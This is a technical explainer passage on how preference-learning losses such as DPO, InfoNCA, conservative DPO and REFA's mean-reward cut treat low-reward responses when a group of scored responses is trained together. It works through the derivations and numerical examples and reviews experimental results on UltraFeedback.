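# How preference-learning losses treat low-reward responses when several responses are trained on together

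## Training on several scored responses to one prompt

Developers usually apply preference learning after a language model has been trained to predict text and fine-tuned on example responses. A person or another model judges several of the model's responses, and training makes the responses judged better more likely. Early methods compared two responses at a time. Many newer ones train on a group of K responses to one prompt, each with a numerical score called its reward. Most groups contain both good and poor responses, and researchers disagree about how the loss (the formula whose value training lowers) should treat the poor ones.

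### The probability of a whole response

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the prompt x and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y, written π_θ(y|x), where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.09. For a response of several hundred tokens the product is minute, so losses work with its logarithm, which is a sum:

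log π_θ(y|x) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(last token)

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is above zero, so long responses tend to have lower totals than short ones. At an average of log 0.5 per token, 100 tokens total about −69 and 300 tokens about −208, regardless of the quality of the writing. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, and a group contains only a handful of those responses. Lowering the probability of a bad response in the group may therefore raise the probability of a good one, or of text that nobody has scored.

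### Where the groups come from

Many experiments on these losses use the *UltraFeedback* dataset (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). For each of its 63,967 prompts, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 wrote responses. The pool included GPT-4 and much weaker open models. GPT-4 then rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate pass, it wrote a critique of each response and gave an overall score from 1 to 10. Later papers often refer to a single reward per response, which *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes as a GPT-4 rating from 0 to 10.

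GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it rated the aspects, but only one at a time when it gave overall scores. Cui and colleagues found that a reward model (a network that predicts such ratings) trained with the overall scores did worse than one trained with the aspect ratings on one of four tests against human preferences, with 62.0 percent accuracy versus 65.2 percent. They suggest that one possible reason is that GPT-4's standard varied when it scored responses separately. A loss that compares rewards within a group relies on a consistent standard across the responses in that group.

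UltraFeedback is off-policy data because other models wrote the responses. The alternative is to sample responses from the model about to be trained and score them with a reward model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drew five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a model called PairRM, and kept the best and the worst. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, also drew five but kept the top two and the bottom two. Such data are close to on-policy but become less so as the model changes, and in one of their set-ups Gupta and colleagues drew new samples each round. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) selects the responses with the highest and lowest rewards, plus those nearest to the mean reward and to one and two standard deviations on either side. It then trains 21 separate models, one for each pair of these seven points.

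Automatic checkers in mathematics often mark a response only as right or wrong. *GroupDPO* (2026) reflects this by dividing the responses to each prompt into a positive set and a negative set, without ranking them within either set.

### The usual aim and its optimum

Maximising reward alone tends to go badly. A reward model is accurate only for responses somewhat like those it has seen, and a language model under pressure to score well can drift away from them, or settle on one high-scoring answer. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from a reference model μ, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

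maximise: average reward − τ · KL(π_θ ‖ μ)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x)) over responses sampled from the trained model, and it is zero when the two models agree everywhere. The number τ sets the price of moving away. (Papers write β or α for it.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, restate an older result that gives the best possible model in closed form:

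π_opt(y|x) = μ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

Here r(x,y) is the reward, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) equals the average of exp(r/τ) over responses sampled from μ. A response therefore gains probability if its exp(r/τ) is above that average and loses probability if it is below.

Optimizing the standard objective makes bad responses rare but doesn't eliminate them. Because an exponential is never zero, any response that μ could produce keeps some probability at the optimum. Suppose μ finds two responses equally likely and their rewards are 8 and 2. With τ = 1, the optimum makes the better response about 403 times as likely as the other; with τ = 5, it is only about 3.3 times as likely. The worse response disappears only in the limit where τ, and therefore the penalty, goes to zero.

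### DPO, and the cut from four responses to two

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which makes the optimum impractical to compute directly. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x,y) = τ · log(π_opt(y|x)/μ(y|x)) + τ · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. A difference of rewards is all that the Bradley–Terry model of preferences needs. In that model the chance that a judge prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Putting the trained model in the place of the optimum gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair:

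L_DPO = −log σ(s_w − s_l), with s = β · log(π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x))

A response's score s is β times the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. In DPO, β equals τ, the penalty strength in the objective. This report uses separate symbols because losses with explicit rewards can set the two independently. The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with weight σ(s_l − s_w), so pairs in which y_l scores higher than y_w get the most weight.

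DPO trains on pairs of responses, but UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so the four must be reduced to pairs. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) took the response with the highest mean score as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. If the four responses have rewards 8, 7, 3 and 2, the chosen response is the one with reward 8, and the rejected response could be any of the other three. They preferred a random draw to always rejecting the lowest-scored response because it gave more variety and a harder task. The resulting dataset became standard, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses it, with about 61,000 training pairs.

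In the example, this recipe always chooses the 8 and rejects the 7 one time in three. The DPO loss contains no rewards, so it pushes down a rejected 7, a good response, exactly as it would a rejected 2. The recipe also discards the two responses it doesn't draw and the sizes of all the reward gaps. Chen and colleagues criticize the Zephyr recipe for this. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) describes the loss of information in terms of targets: a DPO pair assigns everything to one response and nothing to the other, so it can't represent a slight preference or a tie. Pairing the best response with the worst, as Meng and colleagues did, avoids rejecting the 7 in favor of the 8 but still discards the responses in between.

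### Scores, shares and targets for a whole group

Keeping all four responses requires a way to compare more than two numbers at once. The usual tool is the softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one: exponentiate each number, then divide by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every number changes nothing. For a group y_1, …, y_K with rewards r_1, …, r_K, three quantities do most of the work:

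s_i = β · log(π_θ(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x))

q_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

t_i = exp(r_i/τ) / (exp(r_1/τ) + … + exp(r_K/τ))

The score s_i is the same as in DPO. The model share q_i is the softmax of the scores and measures the trained model's relative preference for response i within the group. The target probability t_i is the softmax of the rewards divided by τ, now called the reward temperature. In a loss with targets, t_i is the target value for q_i.

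This formula for the targets follows from the optimum above. Dividing π_opt by μ for each of the K responses and rescaling the results to sum to one cancels Z(x) and leaves t_i. When β is 1, the same operation on the trained model gives q_i, so a model whose shares match the targets has the optimum's proportions among those K responses, though its probabilities for all other responses may be wrong.

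The mean reward in the running example is 5. At the start of training, π_θ and μ are the same model, so every score is 0 and every share is a quarter.

| Response | Reward r_i | Reward minus mean | Share q_i at the start | Target t_i, τ = 1 | Target t_i, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 8 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.726 | 0.402 |
| y_2 | 7 | +2 | 0.25 | 0.267 | 0.329 |
| y_3 | 3 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.148 |
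| y_4 | 2 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.121 |

The two poor responses together have a target probability of less than 1% when τ = 1 and more than 25% when τ = 5. The rewards are the same in both columns, so a poor response's target probability depends partly on the choice of τ. The mean reward is one simple threshold, with y_1 and y_2 above it and y_3 and y_4 below, but others could be used.

A loss can pull the shares towards the targets by using the cross-entropy, −(t_1 log q_1 + … + t_K log q_K), which is lowest when every q_i equals its t_i. In the example with τ = 1, it starts at log 4, about 1.39, and can fall to about 0.62. With two responses and τ close to zero, the targets approach 1 and 0 and the cross-entropy approaches −log q_w, which is again the DPO loss, as Chen and colleagues show.

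A response's share of the group is different from its probability under the model. If training halved the model's probability for all four responses, each score would drop by the same amount and no share would change. The share of the response rated 8 could even rise while the model became less likely to write it.

Reference-free losses compute s_i from the trained model's log-probability alone, usually divided by the number of tokens so that length does not dominate the score. Meng and colleagues argue for leaving out the reference model μ because it is not used when the finished model generates text. In their experiments, after DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) applies the per-token score to whole groups. Without μ, the shares no longer start out equal.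 If y_4 has the highest per-token log-probability of the four responses before training, it starts with the largest share.

### Four ways to treat the 3 and the 2

Given a group like this one, a loss can treat its low-reward responses in any of these ways:

- It can give y_3 and y_4 targets of their own, as Chen and colleagues do in a loss called InfoNCA.
- It can keep them only as a contrast, with their scores in the denominator of a fraction whose numerator contains y_1 and y_2 alone, as Gupta and colleagues do in *Multi-Preference Optimization*.
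- It can push them down directly by giving their log-probabilities negative weights, for instance the −2 and −3 by which their rewards fall short of the mean.
- It can drop them and raise the likelihood of the better responses only, as Tunstall and colleagues did in a side experiment that fine-tuned on UltraFeedback's top-ranked responses.

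## InfoNCA: a target probability for every response

Chen and colleagues proposed the InfoNCA loss in February 2024. It trains on every response in the group by lowering the cross-entropy between the targets t_i and the model shares q_i. Even the response rated 2 in the running example has a target above zero.

### Where the targets come from

The softmax targets follow from the problem of guessing which of K shuffled responses to a prompt came from the optimal model π_opt. The other K − 1 came from the reference model μ, and the guesser sees all K responses with their rewards.

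If the answer is response i, the probability of drawing this particular group was

π_opt(y_i|x) · (the product of μ(y_j|x) over every j other than i)

Each position is equally likely to hold the response from π_opt, so by Bayes' rule the chance of each answer is proportional to this quantity. Dividing all K quantities by the product of all K values of μ leaves their proportions unchanged and reduces the one for response i to π_opt(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x). Rescaled to add up to one, these ratios are the targets:

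P(response i came from π_opt) = t_i

The probabilities of the responses under μ cancel, leaving only the rewards. (Chen and colleagues omit τ when stating this result, but their loss includes it.) With τ = 1, a good guesser would put 72.6 percent on the response with reward 8 and 0.2 percent on the response with reward 2, which is unlikely to have come from the optimal model but could have.

If the trained model π_θ replaces π_opt and β equals 1, the guess for response i becomes q_i. Maximum-likelihood training would then raise log q_i for whichever response came from π_opt. But nobody can sample from π_opt, because it is the model that training is supposed to produce.

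To get around this, Chen and colleagues treat all K responses as samples from μ and weight response i by π_opt(y_i|x)/μ(y_i|x), which corrects for the difference between μ and π_opt. The weight contains Z(x), an average over everything μ could write, which they estimate with the average of exp(r_j/τ) over the K responses. The weights then become K · t_i, and dropping the constant K gives the cross-entropy loss, −(t_1 log q_1 + … + t_K log q_K).

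Estimating Z(x) from the group makes every target relative to the group. Suppose responses from μ usually have a reward of 8 on some prompt, but the four in the data have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. With τ = 1 and the true Z(x), all four would have tiny weights. With the estimate, the response with reward 4 has a target of 0.64, and training pushes its probability up because it is the best of the four. A larger K makes the estimate more accurate, which is one reason Chen and colleagues give for using more responses.

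UltraFeedback also departs from the derivation because other models wrote its responses. But the cross-entropy for a group is lowest when every share equals its target, whichever model wrote the responses.

### The push on each score

Each log q_i equals s_i minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The targets add up to one, so the loss simplifies to

L_InfoNCA = −(t_1 s_1 + … + t_K s_K) + log(exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

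The derivative of the first part with respect to s_i is −t_i, and the derivative of the logarithm is exp(s_i) divided by the sum, which is q_i. Therefore

∂L/∂s_i = q_i − t_i

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it pushes s_i by an amount proportional to t_i − q_i. It pushes s_i up when the response's share is below its target and down when the share is above it. The pushes in a group add up to zero.

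If a response's target were zero, the loss would push it down with strength q_i, which weakens as the response's share shrinks but never reaches zero. A positive target adds an upward push of t_i, so the two pushes cancel when q_i equals t_i.

These pushes treat each response's score as a separate quantity. In a real network, all the scores depend on the same parameters, so raising one response's score can also raise the score of a similar response.

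### Which responses rise first

At the start of training every share in the example is 0.25, and the first push on each response is its target minus 0.25.

| Response | Target, τ = 0.5 | First push | Target, τ = 1 | First push | Target, τ = 5 | First push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 (reward 8) | 0.881 | +0.631 | 0.726 | +0.476 | 0.402 | +0.152 |
| y_2 (reward 7) | 0.119 | −0.131 | 0.267 | +0.017 | 0.329 | +0.079 |
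| y_3 (reward 3) | under 0.001 | −0.250 | 0.005 | −0.245 | 0.148 | −0.102 |
| y_4 (reward 2) | under 0.001 | −0.250 | 0.002 | −0.248 | 0.121 | −0.129 |

The responses rated 3 and 2 go down at all three temperatures. The good response rated 7 rises at τ = 5, barely changes at τ = 1, and falls at τ = 0.5, because the response rated 8 then has most of the target probability. The direction changes at a τ of about 0.91. Below that value, InfoNCA partly shares the fault of the one-pair recipe, which sometimes rejects the response rated 7.

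The dividing line is a reward level. A response rises at first if exp(r_i/τ) is above the group's average of exp(r_j/τ), that is, if its reward is above

τ · log(the average of exp(r_j/τ) over the group)

In the example, this level is about 5.6 at τ = 5, 6.9 at τ = 1 and 7.4 at τ = 0.5. It falls towards the mean reward, 5, as τ grows and rises towards the best reward, 8, as τ goes to zero.

The level never falls below the mean. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which for the exponential function states that the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. Writing r̄ for the mean reward of the group,

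exp(r_1/τ) + … + exp(r_K/τ) ≥ K · exp(r̄/τ)

The left side is the denominator of t_i. Replacing it by the smaller quantity on the right can only make the fraction larger, so

t_i ≤ (1/K) · exp((r_i − r̄)/τ)

If r_i is at or below r̄, the exponential is at most 1, so the target is at most 1/K, with equality only when all the rewards in the group are the same. A below-average response therefore never gets an upward push at the start, at any τ. An above-average response can also have a target below 1/K, as the 7 does at τ = 0.5.

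Later in training, the loss can push up the score of a bad response. Suppose τ = 5 and the four shares have reached 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. The response with reward 2 is now below its target of 0.121, so the loss pushes its score up by 0.071 and pushes the score of the response with reward 8 down by 0.048. The upward push stops when the low-reward response's share reaches 0.121, less than half its starting share. In *REFA*, Gupta and colleagues object that InfoNCA can promote bad responses.

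The responses start with equal shares because the score divides by the reference model, μ. Chen and colleagues also tried InfoNCA without that division, using β · log π_θ(y|x) as the score. On MT-bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, this version got 4.65, compared with 7.63 for the normal version and 6.45 for the model before preference training. It also drifted much further from μ, with a KL divergence of 4.39 instead of 0.47. Adding ordinary fine-tuning as a regularizer raised its MT-bench score to 7.15. The drift suggests that much of the drop happened because nothing kept the model close to μ, so unequal starting shares alone can't explain the result.

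### Shares and probabilities again

A target of 0.121 for a response rated 2 sounds generous. How generous it is depends on β as well as τ. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and model capacity, the loss is lowest when s_i = r_i/τ plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Since s_i is β times the log-ratio log(π_θ/μ), the log-ratios of two responses then differ by

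(r_i − r_j)/(β · τ)

With β = 1 this is the optimum of the usual objective. With β = 0.01, a common setting in their experiments, and τ = 5, the log-ratios of the responses scored 8 and 2 differ by 120 at the optimum. The probability of the 2 relative to the 8 would have fallen by a factor of e^120. For responses of 300 tokens, this is a difference of 0.4 per token, which is large but less extreme than the total suggests. A low-reward response can therefore have a sizeable target probability even when the optimal policy very strongly prefers the better response.

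### With two responses: DPO and conservative DPO

DPO, the limiting case of InfoNCA for two responses, gives the losing response a target probability of zero. The gradient of its loss with respect to the score gap m = s_w − s_l has magnitude 1 − σ(m), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. DPO therefore has no optimal gap for a pair, and making the losing response less likely always lowers the loss slightly.

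A nonzero target for the loser changes this. In 2023 Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers who developed DPO, described a variant called conservative DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write as a weighted sum of the DPO loss and the DPO loss with the two responses swapped:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

The number ε is the target for the loser, and the technique is an instance of label smoothing. The push on the gap is now

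(1 − ε) · σ(−m) − ε · σ(m) = 1 − ε − σ(m)

Conservative DPO's force is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε, at a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, that gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. With the same ε and a gap of 4, conservative DPO pulls the responses together with a force of 0.082, while DPO still pushes them apart with a force of 0.018. PyTorch's documentation for one of its DPO losses calls this setting label_smoothing and says it encodes uncertainty about the labels.

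Conservative DPO uses the same ε for every pair, while InfoNCA with K = 2 sets it from the rewards. At τ = 1, a response with reward 7 paired with one with reward 8 has a target of 0.269, and the best gap is 1. If the lower reward is 2 instead, the target is 0.0025 and the best gap is 6. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) describes a method that varies the smoothing similarly but uses the model's own scores, so the implied ε is larger when the current gap between two responses is smaller.

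The reasons for a nonzero target also differ. The target is nonzero in InfoNCA because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and in conservative DPO because a fraction ε of the preferences in the data are assumed to be reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues make the same assumption about noise but argue that the conservative loss handles it badly, because its average over random reversals does not equal the DPO loss for correct labels.

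Suppose the 8 is clearly better than the 2, but noise reverses one label in ten. Over many such labels, plain DPO already has a finite best gap of 2.2, because a tenth of the data favors the 2. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 allows for the same noise a second time, which lowers the average target for the 8 to 0.82 and the best gap to 1.5.

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the swapped loss instead of adding it and divide by 1 − 2ε:

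L_robust = ((1 − ε) · L_DPO(y_w over y_l) − ε · L_DPO(y_l over y_w)) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the noise, this loss equals the DPO loss for correct labels, so the clearly worse response again has a target of zero. In their tests on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preference data, it was more robust to noisy preferences than both DPO and conservative DPO. Their result suggests correcting for label noise directly if that noise is the only reason to give a bad response some target probability.

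*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) raises a different objection, which applies even when the labels are accurate. It replaces the hard label with p̂, an estimate of the probability that a judge prefers the first response. Conservative DPO keeps adjusting the gap until σ(m) equals p̂. The paper tests this on a toy problem with 100 actions whose reward increases linearly. The 500,000 training examples cluster around actions 20 and 70, and the preferences come from the Bradley–Terry model.

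Conservative DPO fitted those preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action was in a low-reward region. DPO moved probability to a high-reward region. The final policy multiplies each action's frequency in the data by the exponential of its learned reward, so a large difference in frequency can outweigh a finite reward gap. Language models that always choose the most likely continuation could have the same problem.

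I hesitate to call this a flaw in the loss, since a policy of that form with accurately fitted rewards maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. A smaller τ would widen the gaps and change which response is most likely. Still, the example shows that when targets are nonzero, a bad response that was common enough before training can remain the most likely one even after training has met every target.

The same paper proposes a loss that multiplies the score gap inside DPO by 2p̂ − 1. This weakens the push to separate near-ties, but when one response is preferred, there is still no gap at which the push stops. When p̂ = 0.5, conservative DPO pushes the two scores together, whereas under the modified loss the pair has no effect on training. In experiments with soft labels from Google's PaLM 2-L model, the modified loss did better than conservative DPO, which did poorly when most labels were only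 moderately confident.

### What the experiments measured

Chen and colleagues started from the fine-tuned Mistral-7B model behind Zephyr and trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback. They evaluated the result on MT-bench and AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval score is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

One experiment varied the number of responses, K, while always keeping the best response in the group. The average score across InfoNCA and NCA, a second loss from the same paper, was 81.9 with two responses, 82.4 with three and 83.5 with four. These averages match the mean of the AlpacaEval win rate and ten times the MT-bench score. On that scale, InfoNCA alone rose from 82.2 with two responses to 84.3 with four. The added responses were never better than the best one already there, so Chen and colleagues conclude that suboptimal responses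 are useful in training.

The default τ was 0.01, which Chen and colleagues themselves treat as infinitely small. At that temperature, the response with reward 7 in the running example has a target of about e^−100, and the responses with rewards 3 and 2 have far less. Except where several responses tied for the best reward, the extra responses therefore had targets of practically zero and affected training only through the denominators of the shares. The result supports keeping poor responses as a contrast, but not giving them a positive target.

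More responses also mean more text per prompt, so Chen and colleagues compared InfoNCA with two versions of DPO that use several pairs from each group. One uses three pairs, presumably the best response paired with each of the others, and the other uses all six possible pairs.

| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Wins against one-pair DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.45 | 85.20 | – |
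| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 90.60 | 50.0 |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.60 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.29 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA, K = 4 | 7.63 | 92.35 | 56.9 |

At the start of training, every DPO pair pushes its winner up and its loser down by one half. If the three pairs all contain the best response, the total pushes on the responses scored 8, 7, 3 and 2 are +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. InfoNCA at τ = 0.01 gives +0.75 and three times −0.25, the same pattern at half the size. The losses differ later in training, when InfoNCA pushes hardest on whichever poor response has the largest share. InfoNCA did better on the two benchmarks and slightly worse in the head-to-head comparison, so the results in the table don't show whether the shared denominator helps.

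Using all six pairs gives +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. This version raises the 7 and lowers the 2 more than the 3, which seems a more sensible use of the ratings. But it did only about as well as ordinary DPO, perhaps because one-point differences in GPT-4's ratings are too noisy to learn from.

This evidence is thin. GPT-4 supplied both the training rewards and the benchmark grades, so the scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4's judgments. MT-bench has only 80 questions. AlpacaEval has 805, so a win rate near 90 percent has a standard error of about one percentage point, and InfoNCA's lead over one-pair DPO is 1.75 points. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues also note that training on two responses and training on four had the same upper limit of performance across settings. They add that InfoNCA runs sometimes produced models that repeated themselves and that a small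 change to the learning rate could fix this, which makes a single run an unreliable basis for comparing these losses.

The grid search comes closest to testing nonzero targets. It covered τ = 0.01, 0.1, 0.33, 1 and 3.33 with eight values of β from 0.0003 to 1. At τ = 3.33, the responses scored 3 and 2 in the example would have targets of 0.105 and 0.078. MT-bench scores depended much less on τ than on β. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rewards may be too noisy for their exact sizes to matter, or that UltraFeedback's ratings and the benchmarks measure somewhat different things.

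The reason may be simpler at small β, where the scores move slowly and a short training run may end long before any share reaches its target. In such a run the poor responses go down at every τ, and a target of 0.1 only makes them go down more slowly.

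## REFA's objection and the cut at the mean reward

In the appendices of *REFA* (December 2024), Gupta and colleagues object to giving low-reward responses any target above zero. They split InfoNCA's loss into one term per response and point out that each term raises the probability of its response, however bad that response is. Their first remedy is to delete the terms for responses with rewards at or below the group mean.

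The objection holds for each term taken alone. Whether it holds for the whole loss depends on the responses' starting shares, and therefore on whether the loss divides by a reference model.

### One term at a time

Term i of the loss is −t_i log q_i. Gupta and colleagues analyze the reference-free version with β = 1, where q_i is the probability of response i divided by the summed probabilities of all K responses. Write π_i for the probability of response i and S for the sum. Their first lemma gives the derivatives of term i:

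with respect to π_i: −t_i · (1/π_i − 1/S)

with respect to π_j, for any other response j: t_i/S

Their second lemma derives the direction of each effect from these formulas. The first derivative is negative, so raising π_i lowers the term. The second is positive, so lowering any other response's probability also lowers the term. The lemma states the first result only for sufficiently small π_i, but it holds whenever another response in the group has nonzero probability, because S is then larger than π_i. Minimizing the term for the response rated 2 therefore raises that response's probability and lowers that of the response rated 8.

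This is less serious than it looks from the factor 1/π_i, which is enormous for a long response because the response's probability is minute. The score here is s_i = log π_i, so the derivative with respect to the score is π_i times the derivative with respect to π_i, which cancels the large factor. Term i pushes s_i up by t_i · (1 − q_i) and every other score s_j down by t_i · q_j. The upward push can't exceed t_i, so a response with a small target gets only a small push from its own term, however unlikely the response is.

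### The terms added together

Gradient descent acts on the sum of the terms. When τ = 5 and every share is 0.25, the term for the response rated 2 pushes that response's score up by 0.091. The terms for the other three responses push it down by 0.220 in total, so the net push is 0.129 downward.

The same sum works for any response. The other targets add up to 1 − t_i, so the other terms together push s_i down by q_i · (1 − t_i), and the total push on s_i is

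t_i · (1 − q_i) − q_i · (1 − t_i) = t_i − q_i

This summed gradient is the same InfoNCA push described earlier. It raises a bad response only if the response's share is below its target, and otherwise lowers it until the share reaches the target. Gupta and colleagues derive the summed gradient in another appendix, for the version with a reference model. They also write that their lemmas describe what happens "when optimizing each response independently", but in InfoNCA all K terms enter the same gradient step.

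With a reference model, the objection fails at the start of training because no response with below-average reward becomes more likely then. It can hold later if a bad response's probability falls below its target, for instance because of training on other prompts. In this case, the remaining objection is that the loss stops pushing bad responses down too soon.

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explicitly uses the same subtraction in a method for diffusion models, which power many image generators. It turns the rewards in a group into softmax targets and weights each sample by its target minus 1/K. A sample whose target is positive but below 1/K gets a negative weight, so training suppresses it. These weights equal InfoNCA's weights at the start of training. Unlike t_i − q_i, they don't depend on the model's current shares, so a sample that starts with a negative weight keeps it.

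### Shares that start unequal

Without a reference model, the shares start wherever the model's own probabilities put them. Suppose the model before training already strongly prefers the good responses:

| Response | Share before training | First push, τ = 1 | First push, τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 (reward 8) | 0.9000 | −0.174 | −0.498 |
| y_2 (reward 7) | 0.0989 | +0.168 | +0.230 |
| y_3 (reward 3) | 0.0010 | +0.004 | +0.147 |
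| y_4 (reward 2) | 0.0001 | +0.002 | +0.121 |

REFA's objection holds here. The model began with roughly the right preferences, and the loss weakens them. At τ = 1, the loss slightly raises the shares of the reward-3 and reward-2 responses and lowers that of the reward-8 response, although most of the share it loses goes to the reward-7 response. At τ = 5, the loss pushes the reward-3 response up strongly, and that response's share has to grow about 148-fold to reach its target.

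The final probabilities differ just as much. Without the reference model μ in the loss, the trained model's probabilities for the four responses are proportional to the targets. At τ = 5, the response rated 2 starts out 9,000 times less likely than the one rated 8 and ends up only 3.3 times less likely. With μ in the loss and β = 1, the final probabilities are proportional to μ times the target, so the original factor of 9,000 is multiplied by 3.3 and the response rated 2 ends up about 30,000 times less likely than the one rated 8.

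How unequal the shares are in practice depends on the score. If the score is the total log-probability, a difference of 0.03 per token between two 300-token responses makes one share about 8,100 times the other. A difference in length alone can produce a much larger ratio. At an average of log 0.5 per token, a 100-token response has e^139 times the probability of a 300-token one, so the shorter response starts with nearly the whole share. If the short response is the one rated 8, the loss pushes it down and raises everything else in the group.

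Dividing by the number of tokens makes the shares much less extreme. Gupta and colleagues found that β between 2.0 and 2.5 worked well for their length-normalized InfoNCA. If β = 2.5 and the average log-probabilities per token are −0.4, −0.6, −0.9 and −1.2, from the best response to the worst, the shares start at 0.49, 0.30, 0.14 and 0.07. With τ = 5, the loss still pushes the response with reward 3 up by 0.007 and the one with reward 2 up by 0.054, and pushes the one with reward 8 down by 0.091. With τ = 1, both bad responses fall and the response with reward 8 rises. For this kind of loss, the objection depends mostly on τ being large.

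A loss can also keep positive targets and avoid the problem by basing them on the model's current probabilities. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for tasks with checkable answers, uses τ to control its soft targets and derives them from the policy just before each update. If such a target multiplies each response's current share by exp(r_i/τ) and rescales the results to add up to one, the worst response in a group can never have a target above its current share. In the table's example at τ = 5, the response with reward 3 would have a target of 0.0004, below its share of 0.001. The target for the response with reward 7 would also be slightly below its share, at 0.083 compared with 0.099, because the response with reward 8 has most of the current share.

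### Keeping only the terms above the mean

Gupta and colleagues' first fix keeps the terms for responses whose reward is above the group mean r̄ and deletes the rest:

L_cut = −(the sum of t_i · log q_i over every i with r_i > r̄)

In the running example, only the terms for the responses with rewards 8 and 7 remain. The responses with rewards 3 and 2 still count in the denominator of q_i, because the definition of q_i hasn't changed.

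Let T be the total target of the responses above the mean. A good response gets t_i · (1 − q_i) from its own term, and the other surviving terms push it down by q_i · (T − t_i). A bad response has no term of its own, so the surviving terms only push it down. The totals are

good response: t_i − T · q_i = T · (t_i/T − q_i)

bad response: −T · q_i = T · (0 − q_i)

These are T times the pushes from an ordinary InfoNCA loss in which the good responses have targets t_i/T and the bad ones have targets of zero. Deleting the low-reward terms is therefore the same as setting their targets to zero, rescaling the remaining targets to add up to one, and multiplying the group's loss by T.

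At τ = 1, T is 0.993 and the new targets for the 8 and the 7 are 0.731 and 0.269. The old ones were 0.726 and 0.267, so the cut hardly changes anything. At the default τ of 0.01 in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, it would change nothing measurable unless all the rewards in a group were equal or almost equal. The effect is clear only at a larger τ, here 5:

| Response | First push, InfoNCA | First push, with the cut | Final share, InfoNCA | Final share, with the cut |
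|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 (reward 8) | +0.152 | +0.219 | 0.402 | 0.550 |
| y_2 (reward 7) | +0.079 | +0.146 | 0.329 | 0.450 |
| y_3 (reward 3) | −0.102 | −0.183 | 0.148 | towards 0 |
| y_4 (reward 2) | −0.129 | −0.183 | 0.121 | towards 0 |

With the cut, the bad responses' shares fall whatever their size. In the example with starting shares of 0.90, 0.0989, 0.001 and 0.0001, the cut reverses the upward pushes on the 3 and the 2. The 8 still falls, because its share of 0.90 is above its new target at either temperature.

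The drawback is that the loss no longer has a minimum at any finite scores. At τ = 1 it approaches about 0.578 as the good shares approach 0.731 and 0.269, but it reaches that value only if the bad responses have shares of exactly zero, and a softmax can't produce a zero from finite scores. DPO has the same property. The downward push on a bad response's score weakens as its share shrinks. If each score could move freely, halving a small bad share would take about as many steps as all the training before it, so a short run would not reduce the share very much. How far the share falls then depends on the learning rate and the length of training, whereas under InfoNCA it has a target to stop at.

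With two responses of unequal reward, only the better one is above the mean, and the cut loss becomes t_w · (−log q_w). This is the DPO loss multiplied by the winner's original target, which is close to 1 for a clear preference and close to one half for a near tie. The sizes of the rewards therefore still affect the loss slightly, through T, even when only one response is above the mean.

### Leaving the bad responses out of the denominator

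Gupta and colleagues write that only good responses remain after the removal, but the bad responses are not removed from the loss completely. A loss without them would be different and much worse.

Suppose the denominator contains only the responses above the mean reward. The responses with rewards 3 and 2 then get no push, and the 8 and the 7 start with shares of one half each. At τ = 1, the loss pushes the 8 up by 0.230 and the 7 down by the same amount. The 7 therefore becomes less likely relative to the 3 and the 2, even though it is a good response.

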